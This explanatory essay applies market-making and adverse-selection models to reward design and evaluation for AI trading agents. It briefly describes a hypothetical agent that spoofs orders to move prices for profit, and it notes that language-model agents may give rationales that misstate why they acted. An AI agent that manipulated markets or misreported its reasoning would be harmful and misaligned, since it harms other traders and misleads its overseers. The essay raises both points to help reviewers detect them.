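# Market-making theory as a guide to reward design for AI trading agents

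## What a market maker does, and what it means to reward an agent for profit

A market maker is a trader or firm that is always ready to buy and sell an asset at prices it announces in advance. It buys slightly below the going price, sells slightly above it, and earns the difference. Market makers trade shares, bonds, currencies, options and cryptocurrencies. On most electronic exchanges they are computer programs. High-frequency trading firms, which compete on reaction times far below a second, had taken over market making by the late 2000s, as Aldridge recounts in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026).

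A market maker's two main risks are ending up with a position it does not want and trading with people who know more than it does. Economists and mathematicians have worked out, under stated assumptions, what it should charge for each risk. Anyone who trains an AI agent to trade for profit can therefore compare the agent's prices with the calculated ones. This comparison is useful because the profit figure alone does not show how the agent made the money.

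### The limit order book

Many exchanges run a limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices, and match incoming orders against it. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price yet. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against the best offers in the book. The exchange fills the best-priced offers first and, among offers at the same price, the earliest first.

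Suppose the best offer to buy stands at 99.90 and the best offer to sell at 100.10. The mid-price, halfway between them, is 100.00. The spread is the gap of 0.20, and the half-spread is 0.10. Nobody can trade at the mid-price here. It is a conventional measure of the asset's current value, and an imperfect one, since any trader who changes the best offers changes the mid-price too. The spread also doesn't give the cost of a large order. If only 200 units are on offer at 100.10 and the next 300 at 100.15, a trader who places a market order to buy 500 units pays an average of 100.13 per unit.

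Traders pay the spread to avoid waiting. Suppose a seller arrives at ten o'clock and a buyer at twenty past. If the seller had waited, the two might have traded at 100.00. Instead, the seller immediately sells to the market maker at 99.90, and the buyer later buys from the market maker at 100.10. Each has given up 0.10 for immediacy, and the seller has also avoided the risk that the price might fall during those twenty minutes. A patient trader can post a limit order and try to earn the half-spread rather than pay it, but the order may never be filled.

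The market maker now waits in the customer's place and bears any change in price during the wait. It does not choose when customers come. If three sellers arrive in a row, its inventory, meaning the position it holds, is plus three units. If the price then falls by 1.00, it loses 3.00, as much as it earns in half-spreads on thirty one-unit trades. This is called inventory risk, and it exists even without a clever opponent. The usual remedy is to lower both quotes slightly, which attracts buyers and sends sellers elsewhere.

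Adverse selection is the loss from trading with people who know more about where the price is going. An informed trader, who trades on private knowledge of the asset's value, buys at 100.10 only when the asset is worth more than that. A noise trader, such as a pension fund investing new contributions, buys for some other reason. The market maker usually cannot tell them apart, so it has to earn enough from noise traders to cover what it loses to informed ones. Keeping a small inventory does not help much, because even a single unit bought from an informed trader is a loss.

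The better-informed trader's advantage may be only a slightly faster reaction to public news. When news moves an asset's value, every standing quote goes stale at once, and the fastest trader can trade against a quote before its owner cancels it. Aldridge reviews research based on London Stock Exchange message records, which include the failed orders missing from ordinary trade data. The research found that races to trade on stale quotes are frequent, last microseconds and make up a substantial share of trading volume. Firms buy speed both to protect their own quotes and to trade against their rivals' stale ones. In the model that Aldridge summarises, investors pay for the race through the spread.

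### Spread earned and revaluation

Profit from trading divides into two parts. Let *x* be the agent's cash, *q* its inventory and *m* the mid-price. Marking to market, which means valuing the position at the current market price, gives the account a value of

*W = x + qm*.

When the agent buys one unit at price *p*, it pays out *p* and receives something worth *m*, so *W* changes by *m − p*. When it sells one unit, *W* changes by *p − m*. Between trades the inventory stays fixed and *W* changes by *q* times the movement in the mid-price. Fees aside, these are the only ways the account can change, so

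profit = (sum over trades of the distance between trade price and mid-price, positive when it favours the agent) + (sum over time of inventory × change in mid-price).

The first part is the spread earned, and the second is the change in the position's value. For example, an agent might buy one unit at 99.90 when the mid-price is 100.00, then sell it at 99.90 after the mid-price falls to 99.80.

| Event | Mid-price | Inventory afterwards | Spread earned | Revaluation | Account value |
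|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys at 99.90 | 100.00 | 1 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Mid-price falls | 99.80 | 1 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Sells at 99.90 | 99.80 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The agent supplied immediacy twice, collected the full half-spread both times, and made nothing. We can't tell from one trade whether it had bad luck or bought from somebody who saw the fall coming. Over thousands of trades we can distinguish the two, because price moves unrelated to the agent's inventory tend to average out, while losses to informed traders keep accumulating. If revaluation stays positive over a long run, the agent may be forecasting prices well, or it may be moving them.

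### How the goal reaches the agent

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions. For a market-making agent, the state might include its inventory, the time left in the day and the current order book. The action is where to place its two quotes, and the natural reward is the change in account value since the last step. The training program runs the agent through many simulated days and adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more total reward more likely. Total reward usually means the expected sum of all later rewards, often with distant ones discounted.

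Each step's reward is the change in account value *W* since the previous step. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final account value minus the starting value, because the intermediate values cancel. A unit of profit from the spread therefore counts exactly as much as a unit from revaluation, and the training procedure receives only the size of the reward, not the reason for it.

The agent trains in a simulator because an untrained policy trades badly and would lose real money in the market. Some simulators replay recorded prices, which the agent's orders don't affect. Others contain artificial traders that respond to its orders. An agent can learn to manipulate prices only if they respond to its trades, so the absence of manipulation in a replay is no evidence of how it would behave in a real market.

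Agents built on large language models add a second way to set a trading goal. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, describe such an agent as a loop that takes in market information, consults a memory of past episodes, reasons about what to do, places orders and feeds the outcome into the next round. Developers can train the underlying model with reinforcement learning on trading rewards, in which case everything above applies. They can also leave the model unchanged and write the goal into the prompt, the text instructions the model receives, for example by telling the agent to maximise profit while keeping positions small. The agent then reads its own results and may adjust, but no reward changes the model itself. How the agent acts on the word "profit" depends on training that somebody else carried out for other purposes.

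A prompt can state prohibitions in ordinary language, where a reward needs a number, but a prompt is harder to check. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional trading algorithm follows written logic that people can inspect, whereas a language-model agent offers a free-text rationale that can misstate why it acted. The agent's decisions do not reliably repeat on identical inputs, and the vendor may update the underlying model. To learn what such an agent is pursuing, a reviewer has to look at its orders and their results, as with an agent trained on a reward.

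Reported results also need careful reading, because a language model may remember the history on which its developers test it. Ren and colleagues cite *Profit Mirage*, in which the Sharpe ratios of language-model trading agents (their return relative to the risk they took) fell by 51 to 62 percent once the test period passed the end of the models' training data. Xia and colleagues found 80 systems that had been tested in a full loop of decisions and outcomes, but only 47 of them had explicit transaction costs. An agent that trades by market order pays the half-spread on every trade, so leaving this cost out can make a loss look like a profit.

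### How far trading agents are in use at the end of 2026

Financial firms use AI agents widely but seldom let them trade. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) covers a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published on October 26. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents and 46% had agents that carry out actions within preset rules, but only 2% had agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, or expected to within the coming year. The survey is only a rough guide to trading desks, because the sample is small, the firms reported on themselves, and insurers are mixed with banks and investment firms. Its results are consistent with reports about some large firms. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater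 do not allow AI to decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. Quoting on exchanges is still automated, but conventional algorithms do it, and have for well over a decade.

Retail customers have gone further. Robinhood, a US brokerage app, let customers connect outside AI agents to share-trading accounts on May 27, 2026, and Public, Coinbase and SoFi launched similar products between March and June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Robinhood (2026) announced that more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts by late September, though this figure doesn't measure how much the agents trade. In the same announcement, it introduced agents inside its own app that can trade for a customer around the clock. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports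 that these will be open to millions of users, who can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Robinhood says it does not control, supervise or audit the outside agents, according to Finder. For those accounts, the customer's prompt may therefore be the only written statement of the agent's purpose. Seven members of Congress sent the US securities regulator 13 questions about these products in June, partly because they worried that agents with similar training would all make the same trades at once.

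### Three agents with the same profit

Three hypothetical agents start from the order book above, with a mid-price of 100.00 and quotes at 99.90 and 100.10, and each makes a profit of 0.20.

The first agent buys at 99.90 from someone in a hurry to sell and later sells at 100.10 to someone in a hurry to buy, while the mid-price stays the same. The second reacts to news by buying at 100.10 from a firm that has not yet updated its offer. The mid-price rises to 100.40 as others react, and the agent sells to the best buyer at 100.30. The third also buys at 100.10, but there is no news. It then places large buy orders that it intends to cancel, which is called spoofing. Other traders mistake these orders for real demand and raise their quotes until the mid-price reaches 100.40. The agent then sells its unit at 100.30 and cancels its remaining buy orders.

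The first agent profits from providing a service, the second from someone else's mistake, and the third from harming the market. A reward equal to the change in account value is the same for all three. Splitting the profit into spread and revaluation distinguishes the first agent, which earned 0.20 in spread and nothing from revaluation. The other two each paid 0.20 in spread and gained 0.40 on the position. Their completed trades match to the cent, so a reviewer can tell them apart only by looking at the cancelled orders and asking why the price moved.

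The middle case is less clear-cut than its label. The slow firm gave up 0.30 against the new mid-price, but the second agent's purchase also helped the price adjust to the news. Research that Aldridge reviews found that high-frequency firms tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes. The third agent's purchase reflected no real news, and whoever bought from that agent at 100.30 holds a unit that will be worth about 100.00 once the false demand disappears.

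Profit still has merit as a reward. Where rivals can undercut it, a market maker that wants to earn more has to quote better prices, which directly benefits customers, or manage its risks better. But Jonathan Hall, as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued that traders' rewards and the public good can diverge, and the three agents show one way this happens. Competition restrains the first agent if rivals really do undercut it, but it doesn't stop the third from spoofing. It even makes spoofing cheaper, because a spoofer who trades by market order pays the half-spread twice, and narrower quotes reduce that cost.

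## Setting quotes when the only danger is the position itself

This section assumes that nobody who trades with the market maker knows more than it does, so its only danger is a change in price while it holds a position. Its best quotes include compensation for this risk and a margin that depends on how many customers it loses by charging more.

### A dealer without rivals

Ho and Stoll (1981) analysed a dealer who is the only market maker in an asset in *Optimal dealer pricing under transactions and return uncertainty*. The dealer adds a fee to the asset's value when selling, subtracts one when buying, and sells any remaining holdings at the asset's value on a fixed final date. Krause (2005) works through the model in *An Introduction to Market Microstructure Theory*. Buyers arrive at a rate of α − βx, where x is the fee, α is the arrival rate when there is no fee, and β is the amount by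 which the rate falls for each unit of fee. The dealer chooses fees to maximise the expected utility of final wealth. Utility assigns a score to each level of wealth, and for a risk-averse dealer a loss lowers the score by more than an equal gain raises it.

The best fee for selling is

*x = α/(2β) + c/2*,

where c is the fee that would leave the dealer exactly indifferent to the trade. A monopolist who faced no risk would charge α/(2β), because that fee maximises x(α − βx), the income per unit of time. If α is 10 and β is 20, it is 0.25. A dealer who needs 0.10 to be willing to bear the extra risk charges 0.30, so customers pay only half of the risk compensation. When a sale would shrink an unwanted position, c is negative and the fee falls below 0.25.

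The fees rise with the dealer's risk aversion, the variance of the asset's value, the trade size and the time left. Ho and Stoll needed many approximations to get explicit formulas for the fees, and Krause recommends trusting the direction of these effects more than their exact size.

### The same dealer in a limit order book

*High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (Avellaneda and Stoikov, 2008) places this dealer in an order book, where it is one trader among many and its own trades do not affect the mid-price. The mid-price, written *s*, follows a random walk. Over a period of length τ, it changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance σ²τ, where σ is the volatility. In the inventory example, σ is 2 and one unit of time is left, so the final price lies between 98 and 102 about two-thirds of the time.

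Customers fill a quote at distance δ from the mid-price at random moments, at an average rate of

*λ(δ) = A·exp(−kδ)*.

A is the fill rate at the mid-price, and k, the fill decay, measures how fast the rate drops as the quote moves away. With k = 1.5, moving a quote 0.46 further out halves its fill rate. Avellaneda and Stoikov based this curve on studies of real order flow. If the chance that a market order exceeds a given size falls as a power of that size, and the distance the order reaches into the book grows with the logarithm of its size, then the chance of reaching distance δ falls exponentially in δ. The evidence on order sizes was fairly consistent, but results for distance varied. In some studies, distance grew as a power of order size, which leads to a different fill curve.

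The market maker's owner has exponential utility, −exp(−γW), where W is final wealth and γ is risk aversion. When profit is normally distributed, an owner with this utility ranks strategies by

*mean profit − (γ/2) × variance of profit*.

The ranking does not depend on how rich the owner already is, so the best quotes don't either.

### What the position is worth to its owner

Take first a trader who holds q units until the final time T and does nothing else. The mean value of the position is qs and its variance is q²σ²(T − t), where t is the current time. To its owner the position is therefore worth

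*qs − ½γσ²q²(T − t)*.

With γ = 0.1, the deduction in the inventory example is 0.2 times the square of the position. It is 3.2 for four units, 5.0 for five and 7.2 for six. An owner with five units would pay at most 97.80 for a sixth, which is 100 minus the extra deduction of 2.2. The same owner would sell the fifth for anything above 98.20, because selling it reduces the deduction by 1.8. The reservation price, 98, is halfway between these prices. Each further unit is worth less than the one before because it adds more to the deduction.

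### From the dynamic programming equation to the quotes

A market maker can also trade its way out of a position. Let u(s, x, q, t) be the highest expected utility it can reach when the mid-price is s, its cash is x, its inventory is q and the time is t. Dynamic programming finds u by working backwards from the end, where u = −exp(−γ(x + qs)). At earlier times

*∂u/∂t + ½σ²·∂²u/∂s²*
*+ max over δᵇ of λ(δᵇ)·[u(s, x − s + δᵇ, q + 1, t) − u(s, x, q, t)]*
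*+ max over δᵃ of λ(δᵃ)·[u(s, x + s + δᵃ, q − 1, t) − u(s, x, q, t)] = 0*.

The first line is the effect of passing time and random price moves. The second is the rate at which customers sell to the market maker, times the improvement in the market maker's utility when it pays s − δᵇ and gains a unit. The third is the same for customers who buy. The total is zero because u already takes the best choices into account, so u neither rises nor falls on average when the market maker follows those choices.

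Exponential utility makes the equation easier to solve, because cash separates from everything else. Avellaneda and Stoikov write u = −exp(−γ(x + θ)), where θ(s, q, t) is the sure amount of cash that the owner would accept in place of the position and all further trading. The most the market maker would pay for another unit is then θ(q + 1) − θ(q). Call this the reservation bid, and let c be its distance below the mid-price. The best buying quote maximises

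*exp(−kδ)·[1 − exp(−γ(δ − c))]*,

which is the chance of a fill times the benefit from it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*δᵇ = c + (1/γ)·ln(1 + γ/k)*.

The selling quote follows in the same way. Customers here pay all of the risk compensation c, while Ho and Stoll's customers pay half. The difference comes entirely from the demand curve, which is exponential here and linear in Ho and Stoll's model.

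It remains to find θ. Once the best distances are in the equation, the fill terms become A/(k + γ) times the sum of exp(−kδᵃ) and exp(−kδᵇ), and θ sits inside both exponents. Avellaneda and Stoikov therefore approximate. They write θ as θ₀ + qθ₁ + q²θ₂ and replace exp(−kδ) by 1 − kδ. The fill terms then contain only the sum δᵃ + δᵇ, which does not depend on q, so they drop out of the equations for θ₁ and θ₂. What is left gives θ₁ = s and θ₂ = −½γσ²(T − t), the same deduction as for the trader who simply holds the position. The quotes follow:

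*reservation price = s − qγσ²(T − t)*

*total spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ)·ln(1 + γ/k)*

The market maker sets its bid half the total spread below the reservation price and its ask half the total spread above it. A long position lowers both quotes and a short one raises both, by an amount that grows with risk aversion, variance and the time left.

The γσ²(T − t) term in the spread is the gap between the most the owner would pay for one more unit and the least the owner would accept to sell one. It is 0.40 in the example. The logarithmic term, which is 1.29, is the margin. As the owner's risk aversion γ approaches zero, the margin approaches 2/k, or 1.33, the spread that best balances profit per trade against the number of trades. Most of the 1.69 spread in the example therefore comes from what customers are willing to pay, and little of it from the danger of holding the asset.

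| Position | Time left | Reservation price | Buying quote | Selling quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100.00 | 99.15 | 100.85 |
| 5 | 1 | 98.00 | 97.15 | 98.85 |
| −5 | 1 | 102.00 | 101.15 | 102.85 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 99.00 | 98.25 | 99.75 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 99.80 | 99.13 | 100.47 |

The adjustment fades towards the end because the market maker can, by assumption, close any remaining position at the mid-price at time T. At the start of the period, a market maker holding five units offers to sell at 98.85, which is 1.15 below the mid-price. That discount is too large for a position of five units and is a fault of the approximation.

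### The 2008 simulation

Avellaneda and Stoikov tested the formulas with the example's parameters and A = 140. They divided the period into 200 steps, drew fills and price moves at random, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. They compared the results with those of a strategy that had the same average spread but always centred its quotes on the mid-price. They repeated the test for a nearly risk-neutral owner and a very risk-averse one.

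| Risk aversion γ | Average spread | Mean profit (standard deviation), inventory strategy | Mean profit (standard deviation), centred strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.35 | 68.6 (8.7) | 68.8 (12.8) |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 65.0 (6.6) | 68.4 (12.7) |
| 1 | 3.02 | 31.4 (5.0) | 44.0 (11.0) |

At γ = 0.1 the inventory strategy earns 5% less mean profit than the centred strategy, with roughly half the standard deviation. The standard deviation of its final position is 2.9 units, against 8.4 for the centred strategy. Under Avellaneda and Stoikov's fill curve, shifting both quotes by the same amount raises the total number of fills, because the nearer quote gains more than the further one loses. They attribute the lower profit to the centred strategy receiving more orders, but shifting lowers profit because the extra trades take place at worse prices.

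The table also contains evidence that the formulas do not give the best quotes for an owner with γ = 0.1. Such an owner values a strategy at roughly its mean profit minus 0.05 times the variance. On this measure, the strategy calculated for γ = 0.1 is worth 62.8, which is more than the centred strategy (60.3) but less than the strategy calculated for γ = 0.01 (64.8).

### Position limits and exact quotes

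Guéant, Lehalle and Fernandez-Tapia (2011), in *Dealing with the Inventory Risk*, solved the problem without the approximation. They added a position limit Q: a market maker that holds Q units stops quoting to buy, and one that is short Q units stops quoting to sell. This is realistic, and it leaves only 2Q + 1 possible positions. They then wrote u as −exp(−γ(x + qs)) times v_q(t) raised to the power −γ/k, where v_q is a new unknown function of time for each position q. With this substitution the dynamic programming equation becomes a set of linear equations,

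*dv_q/dt = ½kγσ²q²·v_q − η·(v_(q−1) + v_(q+1))*,

where η = A(1 + γ/k)^−(1 + k/γ), every v_q equals 1 at time T, and at the two limits the neighbour that does not exist drops out. A computer solves such a system almost instantly. The distance of the buying quote from the mid-price is then

*δᵇ = (1/k)·ln(v_q/v_(q+1)) + (1/γ)·ln(1 + γ/k)*,

and the selling quote has v_(q−1) in place of v_(q+1). Guéant and colleagues also proved that these quotes are optimal. The 2008 paper had no such proof.

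They found that the exact quotes hardly depend on time until the end is near, and that the 2008 formulas are an expansion that holds only close to the end. Far from it, each unit of inventory shifts both quotes by approximately

*√[ (σ²γ/(2kA)) · (1 + γ/k)^(1 + k/γ) ]*.

In the inventory example, with A = 140 and a position limit too high to matter, the quotes shift down by 0.05 per unit held, compared with 0.40 under the 2008 formula. The total spread is about 1.34. A market maker holding five units bids about 99.07 and asks about 100.41, instead of 97.15 and 98.85 under the 2008 formula.

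The gap is large because this market maker trades so often. At these quotes, about 50 customers per unit of time arrive on each side, so it can unwind a five-unit position in a small part of the period. The 2008 approximation left order flow out of the value of the position, so it in effect priced every unit as if the market maker had to hold it until the end. When customers are rare, this is nearly true, and the two sets of quotes are closer.

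Anyone who judges a trained agent against theory should therefore solve the linear system first. An agent that has learned this objective perfectly will shift its quotes by 0.05 per unit in the example, and a reviewer who used only the 2008 formula would conclude that it was neglecting its inventory. *Optimal market making* (Guéant, 2016) reports that major banks in Europe and Asia use the closed-form approximations from the later work.

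### A penalty on the position instead of a utility function

Álvaro Cartea, Sebastian Jaimungal and their co-authors state the goal differently. Their market maker maximises

*expected final wealth − φ × (squared inventory, added up over time)*,

usually with a further charge for any position left at the end. This is easier to use in reinforcement learning. Exponential utility applies to the final total, while the penalty splits into one small deduction per step, which the training program can add to each step's change in account value.

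The two objectives look unrelated, but φ does the work of γσ²/2. Over a short time dt, a position of q units changes in value by a random amount with variance q²σ²dt. An owner with exponential utility deducts γ/2 times the variance, which is ½γσ²q²dt. The penalty deducts φq²dt. The two are equal when

*φ = γσ²/2*,

or 0.2 in the inventory example. Guéant shows the same thing in the dynamic programming equations. Substituting u = −exp(−γ(x + qs + θ)) into the equation for exponential utility and dividing by −γu turns the price term ½σ²·∂²u/∂s² into −½γσ²q². In the equation for the penalised objective, −φq² stands in exactly that place.

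The equations still differ slightly in their fill terms. With the penalty, the margin on each side is 1/k instead of (1/γ)·ln(1 + γ/k), so the two margins in the example total 1.33 instead of 1.29, a difference that will rarely matter. They differ because the penalty covers only the risk of price moves, while an owner with exponential utility also dislikes not knowing when the next customer will come and accepts a slightly smaller margin in return for more frequent trades.

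Feys (2026), in *Avellaneda—Stoikov and Cartea—Jaimungal as One Framework*, argues that φ and γ should not be set separately. Feys starts from five conditions on the owner's preferences, including that a sure dollar adds exactly a dollar of value and that today's preferences do not contradict tomorrow's. Only exponential utility satisfies all five, and the squared penalty approximates it for small positions, with φ = γσ²/2. The result applies only to owners who accept all five conditions. Many trading desks do not, because they care about the largest loss during the day as well as the final result.

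The relation γ = 2φ/σ² is useful even without the axioms, because it converts an arbitrary-looking penalty coefficient into a measure of risk aversion. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, train agents with a penalty of 0.0001 times squared inventory per step, plus a separate penalty at the end. Their steps last 0.005 units of time, so φ is 0.02. With their volatility of 2, the implied γ is 0.01, a tenth of the value in the inventory example. The same coefficient with steps half as long would imply twice the risk aversion, so a per-step penalty is hard to interpret without the step length. A given φ also corresponds to a given γ at only one level of volatility. Some rewards have no equivalent γ. For example, Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, subtract an amount proportional to the size of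 the position, not its square. They report that this lowers both the standard deviation of profit and its mean, as in the 2008 simulation.

Yang and Xu's results also show how a calculated benchmark can reveal a shortfall that comparing agents only with each other would miss. One of their test environments has the 2008 parameters, including A = 140 and 200 steps. Their four agents averaged between 15.0 and 27.0 there, and the one trained in exactly that environment did worst. Avellaneda and Stoikov's formula averaged 65.0 in their own simulation. Differences between the two programs may account for part of the gap, but it is wide enough to suggest that the agents had not come close to the best policy for their reward.

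### What the objective counts

Both objectives consist of the owner's cash, the owner's position, the price at which to value it and a charge for the owner's risk. Customers appear only as a fill rate, so the market maker has a reason to quote a better price only when this brings in enough extra trades. Neither objective gives separate weight to what customers pay in total, what they lose afterwards or whether they can still trade in a falling market.

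Rivals enter the model only through A and k, and Guéant notes that models of this type do not represent competition between market makers explicitly. Suppose all the rivals began to quote wider spreads, so that customers had fewer alternatives and k fell from 1.5 to 1. The 2008 formula would then give a spread of 2.31 instead of 1.69, and a market maker that quoted the wider spread would still match the formula exactly. Agreement with these quotes is therefore evidence that an agent optimises well against the demand it faces, but not that the demand reflects healthy competition.

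The objectives also do nothing to discourage manipulation. This is safe in the model, because the market maker's orders never move the mid-price, but not in a simulator where prices respond to orders.

A reward can also include market quality. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications*, trace reinforcement learning for market making back to a 2001 study by Chan and Shelton. Its reward combined profit, small inventories and market quality, which included the size of the spread. According to the review, later researchers concentrated on controlling the market maker's own risks.

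## Setting quotes when some counterparties know more

In the inventory models, the price is as likely to rise as to fall after a trade. This is no longer true if some customers know more than the market maker, because a customer's decision to buy is then evidence that the asset is worth more. The market maker's gains from noise traders then have to exceed its losses to informed ones, a condition that *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes from an early writer. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, worked out what quotes this requires. Their market maker has no costs, does not mind holding a position, and faces enough competition to push its expected profit on every trade to zero.

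### The value of the asset, given that somebody wants to buy

Traders arrive one at a time. Each can buy one unit at the ask, sell one unit at the bid, or leave, and the market maker cannot tell who is informed. In the information example, the asset is equally likely to be worth 99 or 101, and one trader in five knows which. The rest are noise traders, who are equally likely to buy or sell whatever the quotes are.

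If the asset is worth 101, all the informed traders buy and so do half of the noise traders. The next trader is then a buyer with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the asset is worth 99, only noise traders buy, and the probability is 0.4. Bayes' rule, which turns these figures into a revised belief about the asset, gives

*P(101 | buy) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6*.

Given that somebody buys, the asset is worth 0.6 × 101 + 0.4 × 99 = 100.20 on average. This is the ask. The same calculation for a seller gives a bid of 99.80. In general,

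*ask = E[V | the next trader buys]* and *bid = E[V | the next trader sells]*,

where V is the asset's value and E stands for the expected value.

A market maker that asked less than 100.20 would lose money on average, and a rival could profitably undercut one that asked more. The market maker posts the ask before the next trader arrives but sets it as if it already knew that trader would buy, so it has no reason to regret a sale at that price.

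These quotes provide a competitive benchmark, which the inventory models could not. If an agent in this market asks 100.30, its half-spread includes a markup of 0.10.

### After the first buy order

Suppose the first trader buys. The market maker now believes that the asset is worth 101 with probability 0.6, and it repeats the calculation from there. For another buyer,

*P(101 | buy, buy) = (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.692*,

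so the next ask is 100.38. A seller would bring the probability back to 0.5, so the next bid is 100.00. One purchase has raised both quotes by about 0.20, although the market maker has no aversion to being one unit short. An observer who sees only the quotes could easily mistake this for the inventory adjustment in the previous section, because both push quotes up after a sale.

Each purchase multiplies the odds on 101 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each sale divides them by 1.5. The market maker is therefore 99% sure of the higher value once it has seen twelve more purchases than sales. If the asset is worth 101, purchases outnumber sales by one in every five trades on average, so this takes about 60 trades. By then the spread has almost vanished. If only one trader in ten were informed, the first spread would be half as wide, at 0.20, but the market maker would need about 230 trades to be equally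 sure. A larger share of informed traders therefore makes the spread wider at first but narrower later.

Glosten and Milgrom also found that when the spread reflects only information, successive changes in transaction prices are uncorrelated, because each price is already the best estimate of the asset's value. A spread that also covers costs or earns a margin makes prices bounce between bid and ask, so a rise tends to be followed by a fall. If the market maker adds c to each side of an information spread Ψ, and purchases and sales are equally likely, the covariance between successive price changes is −cΨ/2 − c². With an information spread of 0.40 and a markup of 0.10 on each side, it is −0.03. A negative covariance does not prove overcharging, since order-handling costs and inventory adjustments also produce one.

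### Who pays for the spread

At the competitive quotes, an informed trader always gains 0.80, either by buying at 100.20 when the asset is worth 101 or by selling at 99.80 when it is worth 99. A noise trader loses 0.20 on average. The table gives the average gain per arriving trader, taken over all arrivals, informed and noise, at these quotes and at two alternatives.

| Bid and ask | Informed traders | Noise traders | Market maker |
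|---|---|---|---|
| 100.00 and 100.00 | +0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 99.80 and 100.20 | +0.16 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 99.70 and 100.30 | +0.14 | −0.24 | +0.10 |

The market maker in the middle row earns its half-spread of 0.20 on every trade but loses the same amount, on average, when the position is revalued, so it only breaks even. The spread transfers money from noise traders to informed traders, and the market maker can prevent this only by leaving the market or subsidising its customers.

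A reward that penalised every customer loss would therefore punish an ideal agent. It is reasonable to fault the agent in the bottom row for the extra 0.08 that noise traders lose, but not for the full 0.24. The agent gains 0.10 because the wider spread also takes 0.02 from the informed traders.

The losses are in money, measured against the asset's final value, so noise traders may still be glad to have traded. Glosten and Milgrom model these traders' reasons for trading as a personal preference for holding the asset or having cash now.

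### When no quote breaks even

As long as noise traders accept any price, as they have so far, a break-even quote always exists. Raising the ask reduces the loss to informed buyers and increases the gain from noise traders, so some price below 101 must balance the two. If half of all traders were informed, that price would be 100.50.

Real customers go away when trading costs too much. Suppose each noise trader accepts a half-spread only up to a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a half-spread of h, a fraction 1 − h of the noise traders still trade. With a share α of traders informed, the market maker breaks even when

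*α(1 − h) = (1 − α)(1 − h)h*.

The left side is the loss to informed traders, and the right side is the gain from the noise traders who remain. The solution is h = α/(1 − α). With one trader in five informed, the half-spread rises from 0.20 to 0.25, because a quarter of the noise traders leave and the rest must cover the loss. With one in three informed, the half-spread is 0.50. With one in two, it reaches 1.00, where nobody has a reason to trade. Beyond that point, every quote that attracts a trader loses money.

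One side of the market can close while the other stays open. In Glosten and Milgrom's example, an asset is worth either 1 or 11, and noise buyers become scarce at high prices. If 30% of traders are informed and the chance of the high value is 0.3, the market maker can break even on a bid but not on any ask. If the chance rises to 0.5 with the same share of informed traders, an ask of about 7.94 breaks even, so you can't predict a breakdown from that share alone.

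A closed market tends to stay closed because trading is how private information gets into prices. Without it, informed traders keep their advantage until the news comes out some other way. Glosten and Milgrom point out that everyone could be better off if the market maker accepted losses on some trades and recovered them on others. One way to arrange this is to give the market maker some monopoly power and cap its spread. Another option is a periodic auction, which pools orders. Aldridge cites a 1992 result by Madhavan that such an auction can keep trade going when information differences are severe enough to shut a continuous market.

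An agent that stops quoting may be doing what a competitive market maker would do, or it may have learned that quoting wide is easier than pricing the risk. To tell which, a reviewer has to calculate whether any quote would have broken even.

### One informed trader who chooses how much to trade

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, traders buy or sell one unit at a time. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) lets a single informed trader choose the size of the order. The asset's value v is normally distributed with mean p₀ and standard deviation σᵥ. The informed trader knows v and orders x units. Noise traders order a random total u, with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. Competing market makers see only the sum y = x + u and fill it at the asset's expected value given y.

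To solve the model, suppose the price rises in a straight line with total orders, p = p₀ + λy. The slope λ is the price impact of one unit. Noise orders average zero, so the informed trader expects a profit of

*(v − p₀ − λx)·x*.

This is largest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The order is therefore β(v − p₀), with β = 1/(2λ).

The market makers' best estimate of v given y must be consistent with this behaviour. For normally distributed quantities, the slope of the best estimate is the covariance of v and y divided by the variance of y:

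*λ = βσᵥ² / (β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²)*.

Substituting λ = 1/(2β) gives β²σᵥ² = σᵤ², and hence

*β = σᵤ/σᵥ* and *λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ)*.

If p₀ = 100, σᵥ = 1 and σᵤ = 10, then β is 10 and λ is 0.05. An informed trader who knows that the asset is worth 101 orders 10 units, expects to pay 100.50 for each, and expects to make 5.00. Ordering 15 units would reduce the expected profit to 3.75, and ordering 20 would push the expected price to 101 and leave no profit. The trader holds back because each extra unit raises the price of all the others.

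Noise traders' orders hide the informed trader's order. If σᵤ doubled to 20, the informed trader would order 20 units at the same expected price and make twice as much, at the noise traders' expense. Prices would be no less informative, since the larger informed order exactly offsets the extra noise. In either case, the price reveals half of the private information, meaning that the variance of v that remains after observing the price is half the original variance. In Kyle's version with many rounds of trading, the informed trader spreads the orders out, and the information enters prices gradually until they reflect all of it at the end. If there were several informed traders, each would also have to take the others into account, which matters for collusion.

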